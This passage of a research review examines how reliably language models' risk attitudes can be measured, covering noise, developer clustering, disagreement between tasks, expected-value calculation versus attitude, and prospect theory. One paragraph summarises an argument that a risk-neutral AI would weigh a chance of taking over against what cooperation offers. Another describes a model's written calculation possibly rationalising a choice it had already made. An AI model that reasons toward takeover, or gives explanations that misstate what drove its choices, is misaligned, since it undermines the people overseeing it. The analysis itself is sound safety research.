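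Some differences between models also disappear in an overall score. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as emotional tone and morality. They separated a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its reactions to particular words, which accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. They treat the general tendency as a bias, but on a risk test, an overall score is meant to capture a general tendency toward bold choices, and a model's reactions to particular gambles count as error. A researcher who wants separate profiles for finance, health and other domains would treat some of those reactions as real differences.

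### What counts as one subject

In a study of people, each person is one subject. With language models, the subject could be a model family, an exact version, a version with a particular system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a persona that the prompt describes, or a version at one reasoning or temperature setting. This choice determines which differences in scores count as real and which as noise. For example, if the same model plays a cautious accountant and a bold trader, the difference between their scores counts as real when the subject is the persona, but as noise when the subject is the model.

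Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between systems came from the configurations. When Anand treated the model alone as the subject, the highest reliability a single judge could reach fell from 0.60 to 0.40. A company that always uses one system prompt should test the model with that prompt, and can't assume the resulting ranking holds for other companies' prompts.

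Personas are hard to measure for a similar reason. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires, using five personas and five supposedly equivalent versions of each part of the prompt. For a substantial share of the questions, changing the prompt version explained more of the variation than changing the persona did.

Extra settings don't create extra subjects. In one check, Fish and colleagues tested their 29 models with three prompts and up to three reasoning levels. That could give as many as 261 sets of scores, but they still describe only 29 models. Repeated runs add even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unknown quantities and found that the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. The number of independent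 answers that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

so 30 answers from one model were worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1.

### Models from one developer

Different models aren't fully independent either. The 29 models in the main analysis by Fish and colleagues come from six developers: ten from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, six from Google, three from xAI, two from DeepSeek and one from Moonshot. Every Claude model has a higher DOSPERT score than every Gemini model. Differences between developers account for about 80% of the variance in DOSPERT scores and about 43% on the large-stakes lotteries. If developers made no difference, the expected share would be 18% on each measure.

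Training shared by models from the same company affects any correlation between two tests. Suppose that Anthropic's training makes models both more adventurous on questionnaires and bolder in their advice, for unrelated reasons. The seven Claude models would then look like seven separate pieces of evidence for a link between the two, although they all reflect one company's training. The main regressions by Fish and colleagues treat the 29 models as separate cases, so the uncertainty in their results may be larger than the published figures.

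Other kinds of test give mixed evidence on whether the developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. But in the study of estimated quantities, models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters.

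Models are harder to rank when those from all developers score similarly, because the spread between them is narrower. Similarity among one developer's models reduces the number of independent cases. Researchers can check for a developer effect by subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores and seeing if the correlation remains, or by leaving out one developer at a time. Neither check is very powerful with six developers, two of which have only one or two models.

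### What a small sample can show

Even if all 29 models were independent, a sample that small would support only rough conclusions. The table shows the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.4, calculated with the standard approximation for independent cases.

| Independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 | −0.36 to 0.84 |
| 29 | 0.04 to 0.67 |
| 54 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| 547 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

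With 29 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from near zero to strong. If shared training made the 29 models equivalent to only ten independent ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.31 to 0.82. Null results are also weak evidence that no relationship exists. An observed correlation of zero across 29 independent models has an interval from about −0.37 to 0.37, and a study of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation only if the correlation is about 0.5 or stronger.

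In small groups, one model can also produce most of the spread. When the nine models in Mikaelson and colleagues' beneficiary experiment chose for themselves, the standard deviation of their certainty equivalents was 0.35 tokens, or 0.16 without Llama 4 Maverick. When they chose for a human, the standard deviation across all nine rose to 0.73 and the order changed, with Kimi K3 going from third boldest to most cautious.

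Researchers can't easily fix this by testing more models, because few companies train frontier models and many of their releases are closely related. More runs and wordings make each model's score more precise but don't increase the number of models being compared.

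## Whether different risk tasks agree

A ranking that holds across runs and wordings may still apply to only one task. If models have a general attitude to risk, a model that makes bold lottery choices should also invest boldly and be slower to treat a patient as an emergency. A general attitude is plausible because a model uses the same weights for every task. Two research groups have concluded that most of the models they tested have a stable attitude of this kind. One group's data mostly contradict that conclusion. The other group's evidence is better but comes from only six models.

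### Fifty models and five tests

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) gave 30 models two tests. In one, the models described themselves as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the other, they chose how much of $10 to invest, with even odds of doubling or losing the amount invested. The paper concluded that models have "stable, inherent risk preferences". An expanded version, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), gave 50 models five tests, 100 times each, and described every model's risk persona as "remarkably stable". Most of the 50 were small open models, and the strongest, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

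Two of the five tests are self-reports: the choice of label and a rating from 0 to 10. The other three are behavioral tasks:

- In the Gneezy–Potters task, the model decides how much of $10 to bet. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet.
- In the Eckel–Grossman task, it picks one of six options, from a certain 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. The average payoff rises from 28 to 36 along the list, and the researchers number the options from 1 to 6.
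- In the investment task, it divides money between a stock-market fund and Treasury bonds, knowing the average return and volatility of each, and answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

Ouyang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for stability. When they raised the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold, each task's ranking of the models changed only moderately, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.97 between the old and new rankings. Models that more often called themselves risk-loving also bet more in the Gneezy–Potters task, and those that more often called themselves risk-averse chose more cautiously in the other two tasks.

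Neither result shows that the tasks agree. The $10 and $100 versions of a question are almost the same question. Two tasks can also both be related to a self-description with little or no relation to each other. If each correlates with it at 0.3 and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at only 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3).

Correlating the average scores that Ouyang and colleagues list for the 50 models is a more direct test.

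| Pair of tasks | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gneezy–Potters and Eckel–Grossman | −0.06 | −0.34 to 0.22 |
| Eckel–Grossman and investment | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.47 |
| Gneezy–Potters and investment | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.54 |

The average correlation between tasks is 0.16, about as low as in studies of people, where Frey and colleagues found 0.08 and Bagaïni and colleagues found 0.20. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the largest average bet of all 50 models in the Gneezy–Potters task, $9.56, but was in the most cautious third in the Eckel–Grossman task. The intervals are calculated as if the models were independent, but many are variants of the same base model, so the true uncertainty is larger.

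Run-to-run noise can't explain such weak agreement. With 100 runs, the typical error in a model's average bet is about $0.20, while the averages of different models have a standard deviation of about $2. But each task had only one wording, and the Gneezy–Potters wording is ambiguous. If "win two and a half times the amount you bet" means winnings on top of the stake, each dollar bet gains about 16 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet all $10. If it means the total payout, each dollar bet loses about 18 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet nothing. The models had to reply with only a number, so we can't tell which interpretation their bets were based on.

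Newer models show a similar pattern. Fish and colleagues found that, across 29 models, tests of the same type generally correlated positively with each other, but lotteries did not correlate with questionnaires or dilemmas.

### Training that makes models more cautious

An experiment can test for a general attitude to risk more directly than correlations can. If one attitude influences behavior in all the tasks, training that changes it should move every score in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on 178 short examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers and then repeated the tests. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions reduces its risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task.

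The largest changes were in Mistral 7B, a small open model with little earlier training of this kind. The researchers also trained separate copies of it on each of the three qualities.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Self-rating (0–10) | Gneezy–Potters bet | Eckel–Grossman option (1–6) | Investment (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
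| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

Training on all three qualities lowered every score, as expected if the scores reflect one general attitude to risk. Training on helpfulness alone made the model much more cautious in the Eckel–Grossman task but bolder in the investment task and in its self-rating. A change in one general attitude would have shifted all the scores in the same direction, so at least some of this change must be specific to the tasks.

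Even the model trained on all three qualities may not simply have become cautious. It bet $0 and chose option 2 every time, whether Ouyang and colleagues told it to act as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. They interpret this as caution that prompts can't easily override, but narrow training could equally have made this small model give a fixed answer. The same training cut Mistral's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, so it affected more than ethics and risk.

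### Separating the danger from the decision

Two models with the same attitude to danger may still make different choices because they see different amounts of it. Sun and colleagues tried to remove this difference when they compared their drone, patient-triage and investment tasks. Each of the six models did 100 trials per task under varying conditions and rated the danger in each trial from 0 to 100. The researchers then scored the model's decision from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). For example, treating a patient as urgent is cautious, and putting most of the money in the most volatile asset is bold.

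For each model and task, they fitted a curve that relates decisions to danger ratings:

P(decision ≤ k) = σ(θₖ − βx)

Here x is the danger rating divided by 100, k is a level on the decision scale, the θₖ are thresholds between levels, and β is how strongly the decision responds to danger. The curve gives the average decision, E(x), that the model would make at each danger rating. The risk score is the area under E(x):

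score = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A model scores 3 if its average decision falls in a straight line from 4 when it sees no danger to 2 when it sees extreme danger. A model whose line falls from 4.5 to 2.5 scores 3.5. Both respond equally to danger, but the second is bolder at every level of danger.

| Rank | Drone | Triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
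| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6). Sun and colleagues compare pairs of rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs. The triage and investment rankings have all 15 in the same order, so tau is 1.00 (p = 0.003). The drone ranking matches each of the others on ten pairs and differs on five, so tau is 5/15, or 0.33 (p = 0.47). All five differences involve Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone task but the most cautious in the other two, so the three rankings are identical without it.

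### What six models can show

Sun and colleagues left out Grok 4 after seeing that it was the exception, which makes the perfect agreement look stronger than it is. Grok 4 was inconsistent in both its danger ratings and its decisions, which might have justified excluding it, but they kept Qwen3-Max, whose danger ratings in the drone task varied about twice as much as Grok 4's relative to their average.

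The agreement is still very unlikely to be a coincidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so the chance that three unrelated tasks would rank them identically is 1 in 120², or 1 in 14,400. The researchers could have dropped any of the six models, which raises the chance at most sixfold, to 1 in 2,400.

The study tested too few models to show how common exceptions are. One of the six changed rank drastically, and the 95% interval around that proportion runs from less than 1% to 64%. A developer who has tested a new model only on triage therefore can't assume it would be equally cautious with a drone.

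The tasks could also agree because of how models use the rating scale, rather than because of a shared attitude to risk. Suppose two models make the same decision in every situation, but one habitually gives lower danger ratings, such as 40 where the other gives 60. At any given rating, the first model is facing a more dangerous situation and acting more cautiously, so it will get a lower risk score in all three tasks. Questionnaires have the same shared-method problem. The researchers could check for it by comparing decisions in identical situations without using the ratings.

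The timing of the ratings might partly explain why the drone task differed from the others. In triage and investing, the models rated the danger when they made their decision. In the drone task, they rated it after the flight, with a record of every collision. A model that flew boldly and crashed might then rate the course as dangerous and look as if it had knowingly accepted the danger.

The models' ranking by sensitivity to danger, β, changed across tasks. Curves with different slopes can cross, so a model with a lower overall score might still take more risks than another in the most dangerous situations.

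### The same ranking or the same level

Risk tasks can agree on how they rank models, which is the agreement someone needs when choosing between models. To keep one model within limits, someone needs the tasks to agree on how much risk that model takes.

When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, all four frontier models they tested became more cautious, but their ranking did not change. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious at both amounts and GPT-5.6 Sol the least. A limit based on the $10 results would have been wrong for all four models at $10 million.

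Two tasks can also show the same level of risk propensity for each model without producing a meaningful ranking of the models. If every model is risk-neutral on both tasks, there are no differences between models to rank.

The studies by Ouyang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues can only test whether tasks agree in ranking. A bet of $5, option 3 and an investment score of 6 have no common scale. Sun and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 in every task, but they set the levels in the drone and investment tasks by grouping the decisions that participants made, so a 4 in the drone task may not represent as much risk-taking as a 4 in the investment task.

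### Who receives the payoff

Changing who receives the tokens in the 20-token gamble changed both the models' certainty equivalents and their ranking. Mikaelson and colleagues found a reliable difference between recipients in five of nine models. The table gives the certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
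| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models took the least risk for a human. They differed more when the recipient was another AI. Opus 5 took more risk for another AI than for itself, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick took less. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no reliable difference in risk-taking between recipients.

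Across all nine models, the scores for themselves and for a human correlate at about 0.44 (95% interval −0.31 to 0.86). Five of the nine scored exactly 9.50 for themselves, so that version can't rank those five. Their scores for a human range from 8.34 to 9.50.

In a further test, the tokens had consequences. When a human received them, each was worth $10. When an AI system received them, more tokens meant either extra computing power or stronger steering of its later answers toward helpful behavior. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none. Of the 20 reliable shifts, 18 were toward the sure amount. The models differed in which consequences affected their choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious when a human would receive money but did not respond to computing power or steering, while Opus 5 responded to computing power and steering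 but not to money.

### Thirteen realistic decisions

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, each offering a choice between a certain outcome and an even chance of a better or worse one. Six concern human affairs, such as medicine, farming and a pension fund. The other seven concern an AI system's own resources and standing, such as its energy budget or how many decisions it may make without review. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13, meaning that its certainty equivalent was more than 20% below the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the pension fund scenario.

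Such scenarios differ in their numbers as well as their subject, and the numbers alone can change how cautious a model is. The researchers therefore measured how each model responds to gambles of different sizes and spreads presented without a scenario, and used the results to predict its score for any pair of payoffs. They attribute any difference between the actual and predicted scores to the scenario. For example, if a model's predicted score is 0.45, where 0.5 is risk-neutral, and it scores 0.30, they attribute the difference of −0.15 to the scenario.

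By this measure, nine of the 13 scenarios made Opus 5 more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted only in the pension fund scenario, and Claude Sonnet 5 didn't shift in any. Their predecessors were much less consistent. Across the 13 scenarios and eight versions of the token gamble, context shifted GPT-4o in ten cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13. Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are more consistent because they calculate the expected value and act on it regardless of the subject.

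In the pension scenario, a fund for teachers can take a guaranteed return or a gamble with equal chances of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% over the gamble, which averages 7%. It calculated that the gamble had the higher expected value but wrote that a shortfall would hurt teachers who could not change their retirement plans. This explanation may not show what produced the choice, but a careful human manager could give the same one.

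The scenario about unreviewed decisions is harder to interpret. Opus 5 preferred to make a certain 14 out of 100 decisions without review over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. This looks like extreme risk aversion if the choice is scored as a lottery. But Opus 5 wrote that it does not value independent decisions for their own sake, so it might also prefer a certain 14 to a certain 45. Asking it to choose between those two would settle this. If it still chose 14, its answer to the gamble would be weak evidence of its attitude to risk.

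### When inconsistency is a fault

The size of a shift does not show whether it is a fault. Listing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent more than having a human receive the payoff did. The larger shift is a fault, because the decision is the same however the amounts are listed. The smaller one may be sensible, since many people want an adviser to be more careful with their money than they would be themselves.

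Betting consistently can also be a fault. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, where players bet a share of their points on a guess with known odds, people bet more as the odds improved. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* found that models changed their bets much less, and two of them bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. Betting close to the maximum makes sense for a player who only wants the highest average score, because the odds always favor the better guess. But a risk-averse player should bet more as the odds improve, even if their attitude to risk stays the same. For example, if the value of points grows with their square root, the best bet is about 38% of the total when the chance of winning is 60%, and about 98% when it is 90%.

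To tell a fault from a sensible response, a researcher can decide whether a feature of the task should affect the choice, then change only that feature. The recipient, the stakes and the chance of serious harm can reasonably affect the choice, but option order should not. If a feature should matter, the shift should also be in a defensible direction and recur when the researcher rewords the scenario. Some of Opus 5's caution may fail that last check, because Mikaelson and colleagues found that risk-averse choices shifted most with rewording when the scenario omitted what harm the lower outcome would cause.

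A model whose risk-taking varies for sensible reasons is still harder to predict. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the more a model adapts to context, the less a test in one context reveals about its behavior in another. Opus 5's scores on the token gambles were close to those predicted from the numbers alone, so no one could have told from them how cautious it would be with a pension fund.

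## Whether the score reflects an attitude or a calculation

Most current models are easier to predict than Opus 5 because they stay close to risk-neutral in nearly every scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that they do this only by calculating expected values and picking the larger number. If so, their scores would repeat almost perfectly even if the models had no disposition toward risk at all, because the arithmetic gives the same result however a researcher words the question. A developer could then rely on the score for decisions with stated payoffs and odds, but would learn little from it about other decisions.

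### Evidence that newer models calculate

Consistent with this explanation, the OpenAI models' scores became steadier over the same generations in which they moved toward expected value (from 7.57 tokens for the full-size GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6). But much else changed between those models, and the whole-token ladder hides small shifts in near-neutral models, which exaggerates the link.

The effect of format is better evidence. Earlier models made more risk-neutral choices when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. If those models had a settled aversion to risk, easier arithmetic should have made their answers less noisy without moving them toward the expected value. But writing out the reasoning could also, for example, lead a model to recall the textbook advice to maximize expected value.

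Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a related pattern across 20 models. They offered each model pairs of gambles and correlated its choices with those of an agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for three frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for four conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing the options or recasting gains as losses changed the conversational models' choices a lot and the reasoning models' choices very little.

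Training in mathematical reasoning seems to be the main difference between the conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it can't show how far the pattern extends.

### Stable choices far from expected value

Expected value can't fully explain which choices are stable, because some that are far from it are just as stable as those close to it. In Mikaelson and colleagues' open-ended scenarios, where the bad outcome was only a lower amount, changes to the prompt shifted risk-averse choices by 15% to 24% of the payoff range. In their threshold scenarios, where the bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, the shift was at most 6%, although choices in both kinds of scenario started equally far from expected value.

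The researchers tentatively suggest that stability depends on whether a scenario lets the model settle on one rule. When the scenario states a threshold, the rule "never risk crossing it" determines every choice on the ladder, whatever the wording. An open-ended scenario doesn't specify whether the model should maximize revenue or be careful with it, so the model may decide differently on each run. That would explain why an added instruction to maximize the amount caused most of the instability in some scenarios, since the instruction gives the model a rule to use.

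This widens the hypothesis from expected value to any single fixed rule. The wider hypothesis is harder to refute, because almost any stable pattern of choices fits some rule.

The threshold results also have a more conventional explanation. Suppose that a bridge closes if traffic income is 40 or less, and that a model counts the closure as a loss of 1,000. A gamble with equal chances of paying 20 or 100 is worth 60 on average, or −440 after subtracting the expected closure loss of 500. The model should prefer any sure amount above 40 to the gamble. It should also prefer the gamble to a sure 40, which closes the bridge for certain and is worth −960. The model would therefore switch cleanly at 40, regardless of wording. It would be maximizing expected utility while giving the harm a large weight, which most people would call an attitude to risk.

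### What the models wrote about their choices

To find out why newer models had moved toward expected value, Mikaelson and colleagues compared the explanations in replies from an older and a newer model in each of seven families. They analyzed all 13,538 replies that chose the option with the lower expected value and a sample of those that chose the higher one. Most of the questions were realistic scenarios. Two models from outside the seven families coded each reply without being told which model had written it, and a third helped settle disagreements.

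Most older models could work out the expected value. Every model except Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that departed from it. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. More often, models set the expected value aside because of the scenario. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 all did this in a larger share of their replies than their successors did.

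Newer models also engaged less with the scenario when they followed expected value. The share of these replies that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6, the largest increase of any model family.

GPT-4o is an imperfect example of a model that calculated the expected value and chose against it, because it stated an expected value in only 52% of its departures. Llama 3.3 did so in 31%. For these two models, a missing calculation may explain some of the departures. The coding also seems to conflict with the evidence from formats, which suggested that older models came closer to neutral when the arithmetic was easier. Both could be true, since a bare token gamble has no story that might lead a model to choose against the expected value.

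A model's written explanation may not describe what produced its choice. In two runs of the pension scenario, Opus 5 had to choose between a guaranteed 5% a year for ten years and a gamble with even odds of 12% or 2%. Both replies discussed the fund's duty to teachers and used a standard formula for risk aversion. One used a risk-aversion coefficient of 5, calculated that the guarantee was better and chose it. The other used a coefficient of 10, which means much stronger aversion, but calculated that the gamble was as good as a safe 5.9% and chose the gamble. That figure is correct only for a single year. Over ten years, the same formula gives about 2.8%, well below the guarantee. Either the mistake changed the choice, or Opus 5 had already settled on the gamble and produced a calculation to support it.

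The coders also couldn't agree on whether replies that discussed the scenario had deliberately set it aside. The study therefore can't distinguish a considered decision to follow the numbers from a habit of doing so.

### Cautious answers to an infinite gamble

A model that follows a calculation can still look cautious when the calculation gives no usable answer. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each further toss is half as likely to be reached but doubles the prize, so every toss adds $1 to the expected value:

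½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

People nevertheless offer only small sums to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models named a finite amount, with a median of $10. At temperature zero, 25 did, with a median of $20.

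The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses. The cap removes the largest prizes, so a cautious player should pay the same or slightly less. It also makes the expected value finite, at $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid that amount at a temperature of 0.7. Since the median bid had been $10 without the cap, at least 11 models must have more than doubled their bids, even though the capped game is worse for the player.

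No attitude to risk can explain this, because the unlimited game pays at least as much as the limited one on every sequence of tosses. The models could be following a simple procedure, bidding the expected value when it is finite and otherwise naming a modest number. That number may have come from the prompt, which gave 10, 20 and 100 as example answers. The game is also famous, so the models could have been recalling what people usually bid.

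Other versions produced similar behavior. When told that they had $100 or $10,000, 13 models bid nearly all of it. With $10,000 to spend on 100 rounds, about half bid $100 a round, the most they could afford. At temperature zero, asking the models to imagine being human made only 23 of 112 response patterns more human-like and left 73 unchanged.

Huang and colleagues did not test people on these versions, so their labels for human-like behavior rest on earlier research. Most of the models also answered with reasoning turned off. Even without a human comparison, the doubled bids weaken the case that the score reflects an attitude.

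### What prospect theory adds

Researchers have also looked for an attitude by fitting a theory of human choice to models' answers. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, used cumulative prospect theory, which replaces each payoff x with a subjective value v and each probability p with a decision weight w:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^β for losses

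w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If α is below 1, each extra dollar of gain adds less value than the last, and β does the same for losses. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight. When all four are 1, the formula reduces to the expected value.

For example, a 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5. The typical human values in the table below give the 5% a weight of about 13% and the gamble a certainty equivalent of about $10.

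| Subject | α (gains) | λ (losses relative to gains) | γ (probabilities of gains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.93 |

The larger models' values are all close to 1, so the theory adds almost nothing beyond the fact that these models reported the expected value. Hartley and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the 56 gambles from the 1992 study that produced the human figures, and its median answer equaled the expected value on 54 of them. It valued the 5% chance of $100 at $5, while the students in that study valued it at $14. GPT-4o did not copy the students' answers, though they may have been in its training data.

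The prompt told the models to think step by step, which encourages calculation, and other prompts gave different results. When Hartley and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to act as someone low in the personality trait openness, it became risk-averse about gains, and with high openness it became risk-seeking. GPT-4o's prospect-theory parameters would not have predicted its result in Mikaelson and colleagues' combined set of scenarios and token gambles, where it was the most risk-averse of the seven older models, with an average score of 0.17 (0.5 is neutral).

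Fitted parameters can also mislead when they differ from 1. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices of 360 people, and both fitted about equally well. The people's risk parameter was 0.04 in the first version, which indicates extreme risk aversion, and 0.87 in the second, which is nearly neutral. GPT-5.1 also scored 0.87 in the second version, but its choices closely followed expected value, whereas the people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with it. This difference appeared in separate parameters for how consistently a subject picks the option it values more.

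Wang and colleagues tried many functions, including prospect theory, on six small models, and prospect theory was not the best fit for any of them. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) tested the theory on small open models under uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and it also warns that applying the theory to language models is risky.

### Why a calculation can still be an attitude

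A model that always maximizes expected value has a risk attitude, namely risk neutrality. Economists infer risk attitudes from choices, regardless of how the subject arrived at them. A professional gambler who calculates the odds still has an attitude to risk.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a risk-neutral AI as one whose utility increases linearly with its resources. If such an AI had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would prefer to cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would choose, for example, a sure $40 over even odds of $100 or nothing. The prediction about takeover is the same whether the AI's neutrality comes from arithmetic or from something more like temperament.

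This reply works wherever the model applies the rule, so the disagreement is about how widely models apply it. Current models do not apply it everywhere. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly neutral on the token gamble but about 8% risk-averse at $10 million, even though the prompt for the larger gamble stated its expected value. A model that only picked the larger number would have stayed neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore say that near-perfect stability on tokens is not enough to show that a model maximizes expected value as a general policy.

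### Tests that would separate the two

Raising the stakes is the easiest test, but it can only reveal departures from the rule. A model that stays risk-neutral at $10 million may have a general attitude or may still be calculating. Tests that remove something the calculation needs would be more informative.

One way to separate attitude from calculation is to hide the probabilities. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The frontier reasoning models moved only moderately away from expected value, but most of the open reasoning models moved sharply. For those open models, risk-neutral choices seem to depend partly on having the odds written out. However, a model can still average a list, and a short list may describe a slightly different gamble. In their example, a 70% chance of $100 becomes 15 wins out of 20, or 75%. Many models behaved more like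 expected-value maximizers with 100 payoffs than with 20, so sampling differences may explain some of the change from stated odds to lists.

A harder test would have the model learn the payoffs from experience. It would choose repeatedly between two options, seeing only the payoff of the one it picked each time. Slow learning can look like risk seeking or risk aversion, so the researcher should also ask the model to estimate each option's average payoff. If it estimates $12 for the variable option and $10 for the steady one but keeps choosing the steady one, it can't be choosing by comparing averages.

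Researchers can also change the form of the answer. A model with a single attitude to risk should rank two gambles the same way whether it chooses between them or prices each one. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, in which the models' choices and prices implied different rankings. Its opening example compares an 80% chance of a $300 job with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends pursuing the $300 job first but, in a separate session, puts a higher price on the $1,400 one. The post calls the two equal in expected value, although they come to $240 and $280. Separate procedures for choosing and pricing could produce this reversal, but a single attitude or a single expected-value rule would not.

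The clearest test would use outcomes without numerical values. A model might choose between a speech that is certain to be adequate and one that could turn out brilliant or embarrassing. The model would have no numbers from which to calculate an expected value. The researcher couldn't call any choice risk-neutral, but could rank models by how often they pick the adequate speech. If those choices reflect a general attitude, the ranking should be similar on large-stakes lotteries, which separate models better than small-stakes ones do.

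Even when a scenario states its unit, the expected value can be open to interpretation. In the pension scenario, the gamble returns 7% a year on average, so a guaranteed 7.5% looks better. But GPT-5.6 sometimes calculated the fund's value after ten years instead. On that measure, the gamble multiplies the money by 2.16 on average and the guarantee by 2.06. Taking the gamble would be risk-seeking if the unit is the annual return, but risk-neutral if it is final wealth.

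## Comparing task scores with what models say about themselves

If a model's lottery choices mostly reflect arithmetic, a developer might learn more about its attitude to risk from a questionnaire, because a question about skydiving, for example, has no expected value to calculate. This would work only if the model's answers are related to its behavior. In people, Frey and colleagues found only a weak link between self-reported risk propensity and behavior on tasks, with an average correlation of 0.06.

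Researchers can look for a link between language models' self-reports and their behavior in two ways. They can compare models to see whether the ones that call themselves risk-takers take more risks, or they can change how a single model describes itself and see whether its choices change too. The two methods may give different answers. Suppose that model A rates its willingness to take risks at 3 out of 7 and turns over 8 cards in the card task, while model B rates itself at 5 and turns over 14. Self-report and behavior agree across the two models. But if a developer adds a prompt that raises A's self-rating to 5 and A still turns over 8 cards, self-report and behavior don't agree within model A.

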